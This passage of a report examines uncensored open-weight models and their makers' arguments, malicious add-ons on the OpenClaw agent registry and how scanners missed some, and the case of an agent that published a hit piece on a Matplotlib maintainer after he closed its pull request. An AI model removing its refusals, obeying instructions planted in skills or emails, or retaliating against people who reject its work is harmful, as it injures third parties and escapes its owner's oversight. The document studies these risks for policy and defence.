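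Bahrad Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer, counted altered models for the paper *Uncensored AI in the Wild*. He found that uploads jumped after major releases, including Llama 2 in July 2023 and Mistral's models that autumn, and grew fastest in the second half of 2024. Builders also changed which models they started from. Qwen's share of the altered models rose from 16.6% before March 2025 to 32.1% afterwards, while the share of Microsoft's Phi fell from 3.5% to 1.4%. Sokhansanj suggests that Phi's refusals may be harder to remove.

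By 2026, new tools had automated work that used to require an expert. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 "abliterated" models that year, up from about 600 in 2024.

### The makers' reasons

The best-known defence of these models is Hartford's *Uncensored Models* (2023), which gives four reasons for making them. Hartford was arguing about models that people run for themselves. He agreed that a chatbot on a public website should refuse to explain how to make bombs or methamphetamine, and he thought OpenAI's choices were fairly good for general purposes.

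Hartford objected that one company's values had become everyone's. He thought ChatGPT reflected American popular culture and a progressive political bias, and wrote that "Every demographic and interest group deserves their model." His complaint has some basis, since hobbyists' chatbots had copied ChatGPT's refusals and nobody outside OpenAI knew the reasons for them. It is stronger for Chinese models, whose developers must follow rules on political content. But many refusals concern things that nearly every group condemns, such as defrauding pensioners, and a model that refuses nothing doesn't express the values of Christians, Muslims or anyone else. Hartford also wanted to remove biased answers, but one reader asked how he would recognise them and whether he would just be adding his own bias.

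His partial answer was that each group needs a model without built-in values before it can add its own. That is a good reason to supply such a model to developers who intend to add values, but a weaker reason to offer it to everyone, including people who will use it unchanged. A host could use gating to limit access to those developers. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* suggests training models to follow the values of a particular community or person, so that people who dislike a company's defaults have an alternative to a model without limits.

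Hartford's most persuasive examples were legal uses that refusals prevent. Novelists need villains who torture and murder, and adults may want erotic role-play. A model fine-tuned for fiction could serve both and still decline to write a real phishing email, but a thriller might include a phishing email too. A model that complies whenever a user says a request is for fiction will also help people who lie about it, while a stricter model will frustrate honest writers. Companies have to balance these two errors, while the makers of uncensored models avoid frustrating honest writers but always help the people who lie.

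He also defended curiosity, arguing that wanting to know how to build a bomb is completely different from building one. Libraries rely on the same distinction, but a chatbot can also answer follow-up questions, correct a reader's mistakes and offer encouragement. Michigan Public reports that Samuel Hunter, a senior scientist at NCITE, an American research centre on terrorism, described altered models responding to a bomb plan with bubbly approval. Hunter worried about the effect on someone with no other social connections.

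Hartford also argued that because he owned his computer, the software on it should do what he wanted without arguing, as his toaster and knife do. Few people would have objected if he had kept the models to himself, but he published them, which lets other people run them on public servers. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, searched seven directories of AI tools and identified 52 web applications that used uncensored models, for purposes including erotic role-play and writing malicious code. One reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of whom paid $19.99 a month. Hartford had said that public chatbots should refuse dangerous questions, but publishing an uncensored model makes it easy for others to offer public chatbots that answer them.

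Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, has a more political reason. He told NPR that a very small group of companies decides what is acceptable, and that if only the powerful had unrestricted models, this would "lock in power structure forever". The concern about concentrated power is serious, and open-weight models help address it because people can run them without a company's permission or knowledge. But people can do this even if the models still refuse some requests. Removing the refusals mainly makes the models help with requests their makers had ruled out. Some of that help is valuable to people who check the powerful, such as security researchers whose work looks like an attack, but much of it would be useful mainly against other private individuals.

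Persuasion has had little effect on the leading makers, although they know the counterarguments. Hartford published *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, an AI-written reply to his own essay, because he expected it to be more civil than his human opponents, whom he accused of "shrill demagoguery". He found some validity on both sides but concluded that his own argument was "stronger and, of course, correct". Public condemnation would probably have had even less effect on him.

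### Sokhansanj's census

Sokhansanj searched Hugging Face for names, tags and descriptions that suggested someone had weakened a language model's refusals. By 9 September 2025 he had found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts, roughly 0.4% of the more than two million models on the site. Together they had 43.1 million downloads. A single popular model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, had almost as many, with 38.4 million.

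The search terms included "uncensored", "jailbreak" and "unsafe", but also "roleplay", "unlock" and "freed". Someone who fine-tunes a model to play a wizard in a fantasy game may describe it as a roleplay model without having changed what it refuses. The census therefore counts some models that don't belong in it, and it misses altered models whose descriptions use none of the terms. The download total doesn't measure the number of users, since one copy may serve thousands of people through a website. Hugging Face also gave no download figures for 837 of the repositories.

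Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe prompts to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. Most of the prompts were plain requests without any trick to get around a refusal. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its grades matched his own on 99.3% of a sample of 300. When partial help is counted as compliance, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. The unaltered DeepSeek model complied with 39%, and the other four with 18% or less. Larger altered models were no more compliant than smaller ones.

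The difference was greatest for harmful instructions, including scripts for fraud, where compliance rose from almost nothing to more than 75%. It was smallest for prompts that asked for prejudice, such as an argument that women are less suited to leadership. Sokhansanj thinks the makers may have cared less about that category. Only 2.6% of the altered models' answers were nonsense, so the alterations had not obviously broken the models.

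These averages do not describe all 8,608 repositories, because he chose models that appeared to have been altered. Of the 20 he tested, 18 had "abliterated" or "uncensored" in their names, so the results indicate that such labels are fairly accurate but are little guide to models that the search caught through "roleplay". He also defined "unsafe" broadly. He wanted to cover Chinese as well as European law, so the prompts included a request for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty. Many people would consider a model that writes the poem safer than one that refuses, and Hartford could fairly cite this prompt to support his argument about culture.

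Lin and colleagues reached a higher total, 11,598, by tracing which models were derived from known uncensored models or trained on data that contained harmful material or lacked refusals. They tested a random sample of 84, and all were uncensored. But the total includes models that nobody had trained to refuse. The most downloaded was Mistral's original 7-billion-parameter model, with over 19 million downloads, which a company had released without training it to refuse. The total therefore better indicates how many models will answer anything than how many amateurs have removed a safeguard.

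### Evidence of criminal and extremist use

People run these models privately, so most evidence of misuse comes from what they write elsewhere. Lin and colleagues found 32 listings about uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced users there gave newcomers detailed instructions and scripts for building their own alternatives to commercial crime chatbots. The main uses were erotic role-play, hacking and writing malicious code. Criminals seem to value the models partly because they cost less than the commercial chatbots.

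Michigan Public gives two further examples. A person in a chat room sympathetic to the Islamic State claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on Trump Tower. On a cybercrime forum, someone who wanted to make scam calls with AI was pointed to a tool that removes refusals. Neither example shows that a model gave a useful answer or that a crime followed, though public evidence would be thin even if misuse were common.

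Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said that models without safeguards could also help catch criminals and support security research, and Hunter thought the police might use them to simulate terrorist attacks. No count shows how common the good or bad uses are. The rise from 600 to over 6,000 measures only how many models people offered.

### Would reaching twenty accounts help?

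In the census, the top 20 accounts accounted for 85.8% of downloads and the top five for 60.6%. One of them, mradermacher, had 1,593 of the repositories and 21.5% of the downloads. Sokhansanj thinks that most of the large accounts belong to individuals or small teams, and that this concentration at least makes it possible to talk to them. Someone trying to spread a safety norm could reach the suppliers of most downloads by contacting 20 accounts.

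Many of these people, however, do not remove refusals themselves but repackage other people's models, altered or not, for home computers. Seven of the 20 altered models in Sokhansanj's test came from mradermacher, all in a file format for home use. Two of the 20 were repackaged versions of models from the WizardLM-Uncensored series, which Hartford started in 2023. If a repackager declined to convert such a model, the original would still be online, and someone else could convert it with free software.

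Others have already taken over the work of a hobbyist with the username TheBloke, who made many of the most popular compressed models and then became much less active. Even if nobody had replaced the top 20 accounts, the other 1,283, which had supplied about 6 million downloads, would have remained. People who had copies of the top 20's models could also have uploaded them again, as Civitai's users did.

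Reaching the twenty main repackagers could still affect casual users. Beginners tend to choose a familiar account because they trust its files to work, and many cannot convert a model themselves. If these repackagers skipped models that advertise criminal uses, or wrote clear warnings, fewer people would find those models by accident. This is a smaller change than giving up all uncensored models, which some repackagers presumably support. But an account that has repackaged over 1,500 altered models is unlikely to examine each one closely, so even a modest rule would need to be automated, for example by checking names and descriptions.

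### Hugging Face's policy

Hugging Face has no rule against uncensored models as such. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt computer systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. It also requires uploaders to "take appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that their files could generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material, according to *Hugging Face Content Policy* (2026), from ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms. The company may also moderate other content, and says it treats consent as a core value when it does.

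The two rules lead to different judgements of an uncensored model. Its maker can say, often truthfully, that they did not design it for crime. But removing a model's refusals raises the risk that it will write terrorist propaganda, and the second rule requires minimising that risk. If Hugging Face enforced that rule strictly, it would have to remove thousands of models. In practice it seems to judge them mostly by their stated purpose, and only some of the time.

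In July, Stokel-Walker (2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*) counted more than 6,500 models whose tags indicated that someone had removed their safeguards. In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3, a Chinese open-weight model, whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The account that had hosted it kept another altered GLM-5.3 with a less explicit name, although users had to accept conditions before downloading it. Other accounts still offered models they described as built for attacks. Hugging Face did not explain why it had removed one model and left the rest.

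A builder could reasonably conclude that the safest response to the policy is to change the model's name. That would make the model slightly harder for criminals to find, but it would also remove the honest description that Hugging Face relies on. According to Lin and colleagues, Hugging Face does not screen for uncensored models in advance and acts only when users report them. The people most likely to find such a model are those looking for one, and they have little reason to report it.

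Stokel-Walker thinks the question has become more pressing since Nvidia bought Hugging Face. Nvidia has a larger reputation to protect, though it also sells the graphics cards many hobbyists use to run these models. Stricter removal would probably push some of the activity elsewhere, since a third of the uncensored models that Lin and colleagues found on Hugging Face had already spread to five other platforms. Weidmann told NPR that he was working to keep his tool available in case hosts take altered models down.

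### The norms that hold

Builders who reject refusals still share some expectations. The most visible is that uploaders label uncensored models as such. The label helps uploaders because people who want an uncensored model search for that word, and it also helps people avoid these models, for example when choosing a homework helper for a child. Hugging Face adds a "not for all audiences" tag, but it only shows visitors a notice they can click past, according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Model Card Guidelines* (2026).

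Not every builder labels a model that lacks safeguards. Lin and colleagues describe a model whose page did not mention missing safeguards, although it listed a training dataset known to contain harmful content. Labels also tend to disappear when someone builds an application on a model. The operators of the web applications in that study had broken the licence terms of at least a quarter of the open uncensored models they used, and they probably treat voluntary labels no better.

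Sexual material involving children is the clearest limit. Hugging Face and GitHub's *Synthetic media and AI tools* both prohibit projects meant to produce it, and builders who defend fiction and free inquiry will rarely defend it in public. Unlike most of the disputed norms, this one is backed by criminal law in many countries. It restricts what people upload or discuss more effectively than what the models produce. This is the one refusal that nearly all the models' makers say they support, but a model that refuses nothing will not make it. Lin and colleagues found that some of the erotic role-play involved child pornography.

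Hartford's essay ends with another common expectation, that users are responsible for whatever they do with a model's output. It relies on users to behave well and places almost no obligation on the builder. This is reasonable when the user is a novelist, but the victim of an anonymous scammer has nobody to hold responsible.

### A gap of about three months

Removing refusals matters more as open models become more capable. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trail closed models, which people can use only through a company's service. He took the best open model's score on a common index and found the first publicly available closed model to reach it. On 3 December 2026, the best open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from China, which scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that score 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon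 Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measurements give longer gaps. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months on its index since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and put the gap at four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private questions, which suggests that public tests understate the gap. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open model, GLM-5.3, matched the hacking ability of closed models from six to seven months earlier.

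A company that makes its closed model refuse to write attacks gains only months before people can download a similar model. Someone still has to remove the open model's refusals, but that does not take long. GLM-5.3 came out in August 2026, and by early October Hugging Face was taking down a version altered for hacking. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic had earlier found that GLM-5.3 wrote working exploits for known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, it complied with every harmful request once its restrictions were removed.

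Defenders can use the best closed models to find and repair flaws in the few months before attackers have an open equivalent. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 turned Firefox's published security fixes into working attacks before users had received the update. The fixes revealed the flaws, so exploiting them did not require the best model available.

Raschka's figure also overstates what an amateur can run at home. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's census was about 8 billion parameters, small enough for a gaming graphics card, while Amazon Ergo has 1.1 trillion. Someone who wants the strongest uncensored model must rent expensive servers or find a service that runs it. Sokhansanj found only one uncensored model among 529 on a large commercial service in October 2025. So companies that host models could still limit access to the biggest ones,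 even though they cannot control the small ones.

Developers could also try to make their models harder to alter. *Open technical problems in open weight AI model risk management* concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make undoing it laborious. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did for biological weapons, seems to work for whole technical fields but not for general tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. It is unclear whether it could work for hacking, because defenders and attackers need much of the same knowledge.

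## OpenClaw and its registry of add-ons

An agent can keep acting while its owner is asleep, whereas an uncensored model only responds to requests. Hobbyists began giving language models open-ended goals in March 2023, when the game developer Toran Bruce Richards released Auto-GPT. The program prompted OpenAI's GPT-4 to break a goal into steps, carried out a step such as a web search, and returned the result to the model to choose the next step. Users had to approve each step by default, but they could turn this off with a "continuous mode", which came with a warning that the program might run forever or do things they would not have authorised.

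In April 2023 an anonymous user turned on Auto-GPT's continuous mode and gave it a list of goals that included destroying humanity. The agent, called ChaosGPT, looked up nuclear weapons, failed to recruit another AI model and posted threats on Twitter until the site suspended its account. It did no damage because it could do little except search and post. By contrast, OpenClaw, which became popular in January 2026, works from inside its owner's accounts.

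### How the agent and its skills work

The Austrian developer Peter Steinberger released OpenClaw in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. It was renamed twice in the last week of January, first after the AI company Anthropic objected that "Clawd" was too close to "Claude" (Sergey, 2026, *OpenClaw security 101*). By 26 March, the project had 337,000 stars (users' bookmarks) on GitHub, and its public registry, ClawHub, offered more than 37,200 skills, or add-ons (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *OpenClaw Ecosystem Security Report*).

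The owner installs OpenClaw on a computer and connects it to a language model, a messaging app such as WhatsApp, and the accounts it should manage. If the owner messages it to move a dentist's appointment, a part of the program called the gateway passes the message to the model, along with notes from earlier conversations. The model chooses an action, such as opening the calendar, and the program carries it out with the owner's privileges. The program then sends the result back to the model, which chooses the next action, such as emailing the dentist. OpenClaw can also run commands, change files and run tasks on a schedule.

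The agent sees a short description of each installed skill and loads the full instructions when they seem relevant. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) examined 67,453 skills and found that only a fifth came with any files besides the instructions, so someone who cannot program can write a skill.

The model is easy to deceive because it receives instructions and information as the same stream of text. Sergey cites Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to send messages out. An agent with all three may read a stranger's email, mistake a sentence in it for an instruction, and forward private files. A malicious skill can work without this mistake, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's instructions.

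Owners can also lose money without an attacker. Benjamin De Kraker, a former developer at the AI company xAI, spent $20 overnight on an agent that checked the time every half hour.

### The first malicious skills

Thieves began using the registry almost as soon as hobbyists did. Tom's Hardware's *Malicious OpenClaw ‘skill’ targets crypto users on ClawHub* reports that researchers found at least 14 malicious skills uploaded between 27 and 29 January, one of which had appeared on the registry's front page. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) puts the number at more than 230 by 1 February.

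Most of the malicious add-ons imitated useful tools, such as a cryptocurrency wallet tracker or a program that summarises YouTube videos. Their professional-looking instructions included a step in which the user first installed another program, which stole passwords, browser data and the keys to cryptocurrency wallets. A few used other methods, including one that posed as a weather tool and copied the agent's stored credentials to an outsider.

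These skills broke the norm that a skill should do only what its author openly says it does. Few hobbyists would dispute that norm, and persuasion was useless against the people who broke it. The registry's operators could remove the skills, but only after someone found them.

### Why the audits disagree

*ClawHavoc* (2026), by the security company Koi, reports the best-known audit of ClawHub. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used his own OpenClaw agent to help examine all 2,857 skills then on the registry, and checked the findings himself. He counted 341 (12%) as malicious, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign, which Koi named ClawHavoc.

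*Helpful Skills or Hidden Payloads?*, from the security company Bitdefender, gives a higher figure. Around 17% of the skills the company analysed in the first week of February behaved maliciously. The paper does not state how many skills that was, but Bitdefender elsewhere reports that its initial scans found almost 900 malicious ones. If both figures come from the same scans, Bitdefender analysed about 5,300 skills, nearly twice as many as Koi.

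*ClawdPwned*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, found that only 49 of 2,556 skills (2%) were likely malicious. The number of GitHub stars it mentions suggests its sample also dates from early February.

| Audit | Date of sample | Skills examined | What was counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Koi | Start of February | 2,857 | Malicious skills | 341 (12%) |
| Koi, update | 16 February | Over 10,700 | Malicious skills | 824 (under 8%) |
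| Bitdefender | First week of February | Not stated | Malicious behaviour | About 17% |
| *ClawdPwned* | Probably early February | 2,556 | Likely malicious skills | 49 (2%) |
| Chen and colleagues | Up to 18 March | 21,420 | Skills ever rated risky | 9,837 (46%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | Skills rated malicious | 206 (0.3%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 31 May | 67,453 | Skills rated suspicious | 25,504 (38%) |

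Duplicate uploads explain much of the variation among the early figures. The ClawHavoc uploaders published the same skill dozens of times under slightly different names, and Bitdefender linked 199 skills to one user. Without that campaign, Koi's total would have been six malicious skills out of 2,522, or 0.2%. Samples taken a few days apart would give very different percentages if the uploaders had added copies or the registry had deleted some in between.

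The auditors also looked for different things. Koi mainly found skills that installed malware or stole credentials. *ClawdPwned* used a general list of risks in language-model applications, published by OWASP, a software security non-profit. The paper's examples include a skill that collects card details and makes purchases on its own, and another that uses multiple accounts to manipulate votes on Reddit. None of the five skills named in the paper's abstract is on Koi's published list of 341, so the smaller count is not simply the result of a stricter standard.

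The two largest percentages, 46% and 38%, mostly reflect how much power skills need. Chen and colleagues counted any skill that the registry or an outside scanning service had ever marked as risky. They caution that such a warning does not imply bad intent. For example, a skill that manages email needs the password, which a scanner may reasonably flag.

Koc and colleagues, who work for the OpenClaw Foundation and Nvidia, compared three scanners on the same skills. VirusTotal, a service that runs files past about seventy antivirus programs, flagged 73% of the skills that the registry rated malicious. Nvidia's SkillSpector, which analyses what a skill instructs an agent to do, flagged 7% of the malicious skills but 75% of those rated suspicious. The third scanner searches for risky patterns in code and text. All three agreed on only 468 skills, and 82% of the flagged skills had a flag from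 only one scanner. A language model gave nearly all the final ratings after seeing the scanners' results. Koc and colleagues do not present these ratings as verified fact or as an estimate of how common malicious skills are.

Koi and Bitdefender sell security products, and both used their findings to promote a tool for checking skills, so they gain from alarming numbers. But the campaign was almost certainly real, because Koi listed every skill it had counted and both companies traced malicious skills to the same server. Bitdefender's 17% is harder to trust because nobody can check it without the sample.

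None of these audits counted victims. The share of listings flagged is a poor guide to an ordinary user's risk, because people choose popular skills rather than random ones. In Chen and colleagues' sample, half the skills had 265 downloads or fewer, while the top 5% had at least 2,583.

### What owners are supposed to do

OpenClaw's developers ask owners to isolate the agent, limit what it can reach and install only skills they understand. In the May 2026 version of their security guide, they told owners to "Start with the smallest access that still works" and widen it gradually. They recommended having one user per machine, keeping secret files out of the agent's reach, treating skill folders as trusted code and restricting who can change those folders. They also admitted that no setup is perfectly secure.

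OpenClaw's *Security Audits* also lists things to check before installing a skill, including its publisher, source, required permissions and any scanner warnings. It summarizes this advice as "Install only content you understand and trust."

A tutorial from Datawhale, a Chinese learning community, repeats this advice. It suggests running the agent on a cloud server, keeping confidential files away from it and installing a "Skill Vetter" before any other skill. The last suggestion requires some care, because Koi later found fake security scanners among the malicious skills.

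Nobody can make an owner follow these norms, and following them makes the agent less useful. For example, an agent that can't read its owner's email can't answer it. The developers made a similar trade-off. In May, by default, OpenClaw ran commands on the owner's computer without asking for approval, and owners had to turn on the sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits the damage a command can do. The guide called the absence of approval prompts "intentional UX", meaning a deliberate choice about the user experience. Three years earlier, Auto-GPT asked for permission at every step unless the user chose otherwise.

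Someone who installed OpenClaw and kept the default settings went against much of the advice on isolation. Defaults probably influence more owners than a security guide does, because many never open one. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (2026) describes a growing group of users without specialist knowledge.

Most skills are a single document, so reading one before installing it is practical. An attentive beginner might notice that a YouTube summariser asks for an unrelated download. But two of the skills Koi found had a back door hidden among hundreds of lines of working code for searching a betting market, and probably only an experienced programmer would spot it.

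### How many owners follow the advice

Researchers have mostly measured one kind of carelessness, which is leaving the gateway reachable from the public internet. OpenClaw's developers intended the gateway to accept connections only from the owner's computer. A stranger who takes control of the gateway can use everything the agent can.

Sergey reports that Censys, a company that scans the internet, saw the number of exposed installations rise in under a week from about 1,000 to 21,639 on 31 January. Chen and colleagues cite a later count of more than 135,000. *ASTELD* (2026), a paper on classifying agents, cites about 500,000 in late March. Of these, it reports that more than 30,000 had serious security risks and over 15,000 could be taken over directly through known flaws.

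These numbers show that tens of thousands of people ran the agent unsafely, but not what share of owners did, because nobody knows how many installations exist and the counts come from different scans. A reachable installation may still be protected, since a gateway can require a password. Based on the figures in *ASTELD*, about 3% of the reachable installations were directly exploitable.

The scans may even count some people who were trying to follow the advice. Over 30% of the installations that Censys found were on Alibaba's cloud service. An owner who rents a server to isolate the agent from personal files can easily leave the gateway open to the internet by mistake. *ASTELD* lists cloud hosting and badly configured containers (packages for running a program separately from the rest of a computer) among the causes of exposure. The scans miss owners who give the agent full access to a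 family laptop behind a home router.

By October 2026, OpenClaw's *Security* described the program's defaults as "conservative". A normal installation accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and a stranger who messages the agent usually gets a pairing code instead of an answer. Both settings were already defaults in May. The page also notes that the container version is exposed by default and needs a password, so owners who choose it for isolation still have to secure it.

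There is less evidence on whether people read skills before installing them. On 28 January the security researcher Jamieson O'Reilly uploaded a harmless skill to ClawHub and inflated its download count to more than 4,000. He then tracked installations in seven countries. Some users evidently trusted the faked count, though the test doesn't show how many had also read the skill. OpenClaw later made O'Reilly its lead security adviser.

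### The registry's measures

At first the registry relied on its users to catch problems. A publisher needed only a GitHub account that was at least a week old. Signed-in users could report a skill, and the site automatically hid any skill that more than three people reported. This took little work from the operators, but someone had to notice the problem first, often after installing the skill.

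Scanning began in early February, within days of Koi's report. *OpenClaw Adds VirusTotal Scanning to AI Agent Marketplace* (Underhill, 2026) describes it as a response to reports of hundreds of malicious skills. OpenClaw explained the procedure in its announcement. The registry packs a new skill into one file and computes a fingerprint of it. If VirusTotal has not already analysed a file with that fingerprint, the registry uploads the whole skill. A language model then summarises what the skill does, including whether it downloads other programs or tries to make the agent behave unsafely. The registry approves a skill rated benign, puts a warning on a suspicious one and blocks downloads of a malicious one. It rescans every active skill daily.

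Checking skills at publication was a sensible priority. Chen and colleagues reconstructed the version histories of 18,682 skills and found that 9,040 were rated risky from their first version, while only 35 became risky later, half of them within about an hour of first appearing.

The developers wrote that scanning was "not a silver bullet", because a skill can use ordinary language to make an agent do harm without containing anything an antivirus program would detect.

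The operators also removed skills and banned publishers. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that the operators had deleted the skills from the early campaigns or marked them as malicious. OpenClaw's *Moderation and Account Safety* describes further steps, including holding a publisher's new uploads for review and cancelling the credentials that let an account publish automatically. Banned publishers can appeal.

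By May the registry also had a written policy, OpenClaw's *Acceptable Usage*, which banned skills for stalking, scams, spam, impersonation and getting around bans on other sites. By June, OpenClaw had also prohibited publishers from flooding the registry with near-identical skills, faking download counts and opening new accounts to avoid a ban. The ClawHavoc uploaders had flooded the registry with such skills in January, and O'Reilly had demonstrated that download counts could be faked.

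On 1 June the registry announced that Nvidia would help screen skills. Koc and colleagues also describe a plan for digital signatures, which would let users verify who published a skill, but the registry had not introduced signatures when they wrote.

### What got past the scanners

Unit 42 examined the registry between February and May and found five malicious skills that nobody had blocked. One account published two of them on 17 May, presenting them as assistants for financial traders. They used nearly the same trick as the February campaign to install a password-stealing program on Macs. The registry's audit had passed one and given no verdict on the other.

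A third skill delivered the original campaign's malware in a file that scanners were likely to skip. The security company JFrog had publicly exposed the skill in March, but the registry still had not removed it by mid-May.

The other two contained no conventional malware. The first presented itself as an adviser on banks and brokers and made the agent send users through links that earned its publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommended products at any time without updating the skill. The second had agents pool their owners' cryptocurrency to launch a new token. Its operator could buy first at the lowest price and later sell to outsiders who mistook the agents' purchases for real demand.

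Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such skills and now lists Koi's product as its own, so the two companies' reports are not independent. Still, Unit 42 documented each of the five cases in detail, and OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them.

Five skills cannot show how many others the scanners missed. On 31 May the registry rated 0.3% of skills malicious, far below Koi's 12% in February, probably partly because of screening and removals. But the May figure depends on the same kind of automated review that had passed some of Unit 42's examples, and the registry had grown more than twentyfold since February. Even if malicious skills are now rare among listings, 206 of them could affect many people.

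Some of the barred activity came back through new accounts and a new server, and some moved into forms that antivirus programs handle badly, such as commission links. By 1 February, researchers cited by ThaiCERT had already found malicious skills on both GitHub and ClawHub, and an agent can use skills from either.

The registry's openness about its scanning can also help thieves. Publishers can download the scan results for a blocked version, correct the problem and upload it again. In July, OpenClaw released *ClawScan* (2026), a free program that runs several skill scanners and has a model judge the results. These measures help honest hobbyists whose skills were wrongly blocked and let other registries check skills, but they also let a thief test a malicious skill privately until it passes.

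### Protection for owners and for everyone else

One would expect norms that protect owners to spread faster than norms that protect others. A hobbyist who ignores the advice on isolation may lose passwords or money, whereas strangers bear the harm from a skill for sending spam, and the hobbyist who built it may lose nothing.

The published advice fits this expectation. Tom's Hardware's report on the first malicious uploads already quoted the project's warning to treat skills as trusted code. The rules against stalking, spam and impersonation were in place by May, though they may have existed earlier. Datawhale's three main recommendations all protect the owner. Even when OpenClaw warns that an agent may send messages in its owner's name, it describes the harm as damage to the owner's relationships or reputation.

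Screening is also designed mainly to protect the person who installs a skill. According to *Security Audits*, it mainly checks whether a skill's description, permissions and contents match what users would reasonably expect. A skill that openly offers to send thousands of unwanted sales emails could pass, because it does what its user expects. *Acceptable Usage* forbids such a skill, but enforcement relies more on reports and staff review than on screening. Recipients are unlikely to know which skill produced the emails, and to report it they would need an account on a registry they may never have heard of.

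Some measures protect both owners and other people. Limiting an agent's permissions makes it less useful to a thief and less able to bother strangers. Preventing hijacking also protects the owner's friends, whom a hijacked agent can defraud. Running an agent on a separate server does less for other people, because an agent with access to its owner's email account can still write to anyone. In October, agents with access to the messaging tool could by default send messages across conversations and apps, and owners had to change a setting to restrict this.

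This comparison covers advice, rules and tools, for which there are dated documents. It is unknown whether owners' conduct changed in the same order. Counts of exposed installations roughly measure how well owners protect themselves, but there is no similar count of agents that harass or burden strangers. Some of those strangers have had to write their own rules.

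## Open-source maintainers' rules for other people's agents

The volunteers who maintain open-source software are among the strangers who have to deal with hobbyists' agents. Outsiders can propose improvements to a project by copying its code, changing it and submitting the change as a pull request. A maintainer then reads the request and either merges it into the official version or closes it. An agent can write a pull request in minutes, but a person still has to review it.

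### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Matplotlib is a Python library for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, puts its downloads at about 130 million a month in his first post about the MJ Rathbun incident. In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun submitted a small change intended to make the library faster. Willison (2026) noted that the account's profile displayed crab and lobster emoji of the kind associated with OpenClaw. Shambaugh closed the pull request. The agent, which went by MJ Rathbun, replied with a link to an 1,100-word blog post it had published about him. The AI Incident Database's *MJ Rathbun* dates the incident to 11 February and records that the post accused him of bias and "gatekeeping".

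In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh gives two reasons for closing the pull request. Matplotlib required a human in the loop for new code, and it had set this task aside for beginners. He had spent longer describing the problem and measuring the possible gain than the fix would have taken, because he wanted a newcomer to learn from it. The maintainers later decided that the improvement was too fragile and varied too much between machines to merge, whoever had submitted it.

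In a later post, preserved by the Longterm Wiki, the agent wrote that it had "crossed a line", but the attack stayed online. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, mostly where people had linked directly to its post. The news site Ars Technica then published an article containing quotations that an AI tool had invented and attributed to him. It later withdrew the article.

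### What the agent's owner said

The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the owner came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment". Shambaugh published parts of the owner's statement in the fourth instalment of *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The owner had run OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts to keep personal data from leaking. OpenClaw's developers advise roughly this setup, but it did not protect Shambaugh.

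The agent's job was to find bugs in scientific software, fix them and submit the fixes. The owner told it to check for replies on a schedule and to blog about its work, so that the owner could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment on one of its submissions, the owner usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". After it reported the criticism of its attack, the owner told it to act more professionally.

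The owner denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication. The statement actually reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the context suggests a missing "not".

OpenClaw agents take their personality from a text file called SOUL.md. Rathbun's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and included instructions not to stand down when it was right and to champion free speech. It also included the line "Don't be an asshole" and had no instruction to attack anyone. An agent can edit this file, and Rathbun's owner did not know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared.

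Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote the attack without direction, 20% that the owner ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person had only pretended to be an agent. His best evidence, in the third instalment, is the account's activity log. The account was active day and night for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That makes it very likely that software did the posting, but the owner could have messaged the agent at any time.

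No outsider has seen the agent's logs or confirmed that the published personality file is genuine. The owner switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did. The owner left the agent running for six days after the attack, regardless of who decided on it.

### What a maintainer can withhold

The owner wanted to find out whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and only the software's maintainers could allow that. They could make that decision without knowing who the owner was or having any control over the agent. Other owners may want a more impressive GitHub profile or be curious about what their agents can do, and a merged pull request serves those purposes too.

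Faceswap's leaders had a similar power when they refused to help people make pornography, but a competent user could make it without their help. A maintainer's approval is much harder to do without, because an agent's owner can fork Matplotlib and add any code they like, but Matplotlib's users will not download the fork.

Maintainers have power only over what their project controls. Matplotlib could reject Rathbun's code, but it could not take down a post on the agent's own website. Maintainers also spend time on each request before refusing it, and most of the rules projects have written are meant to reduce that time.

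### The rules projects have written

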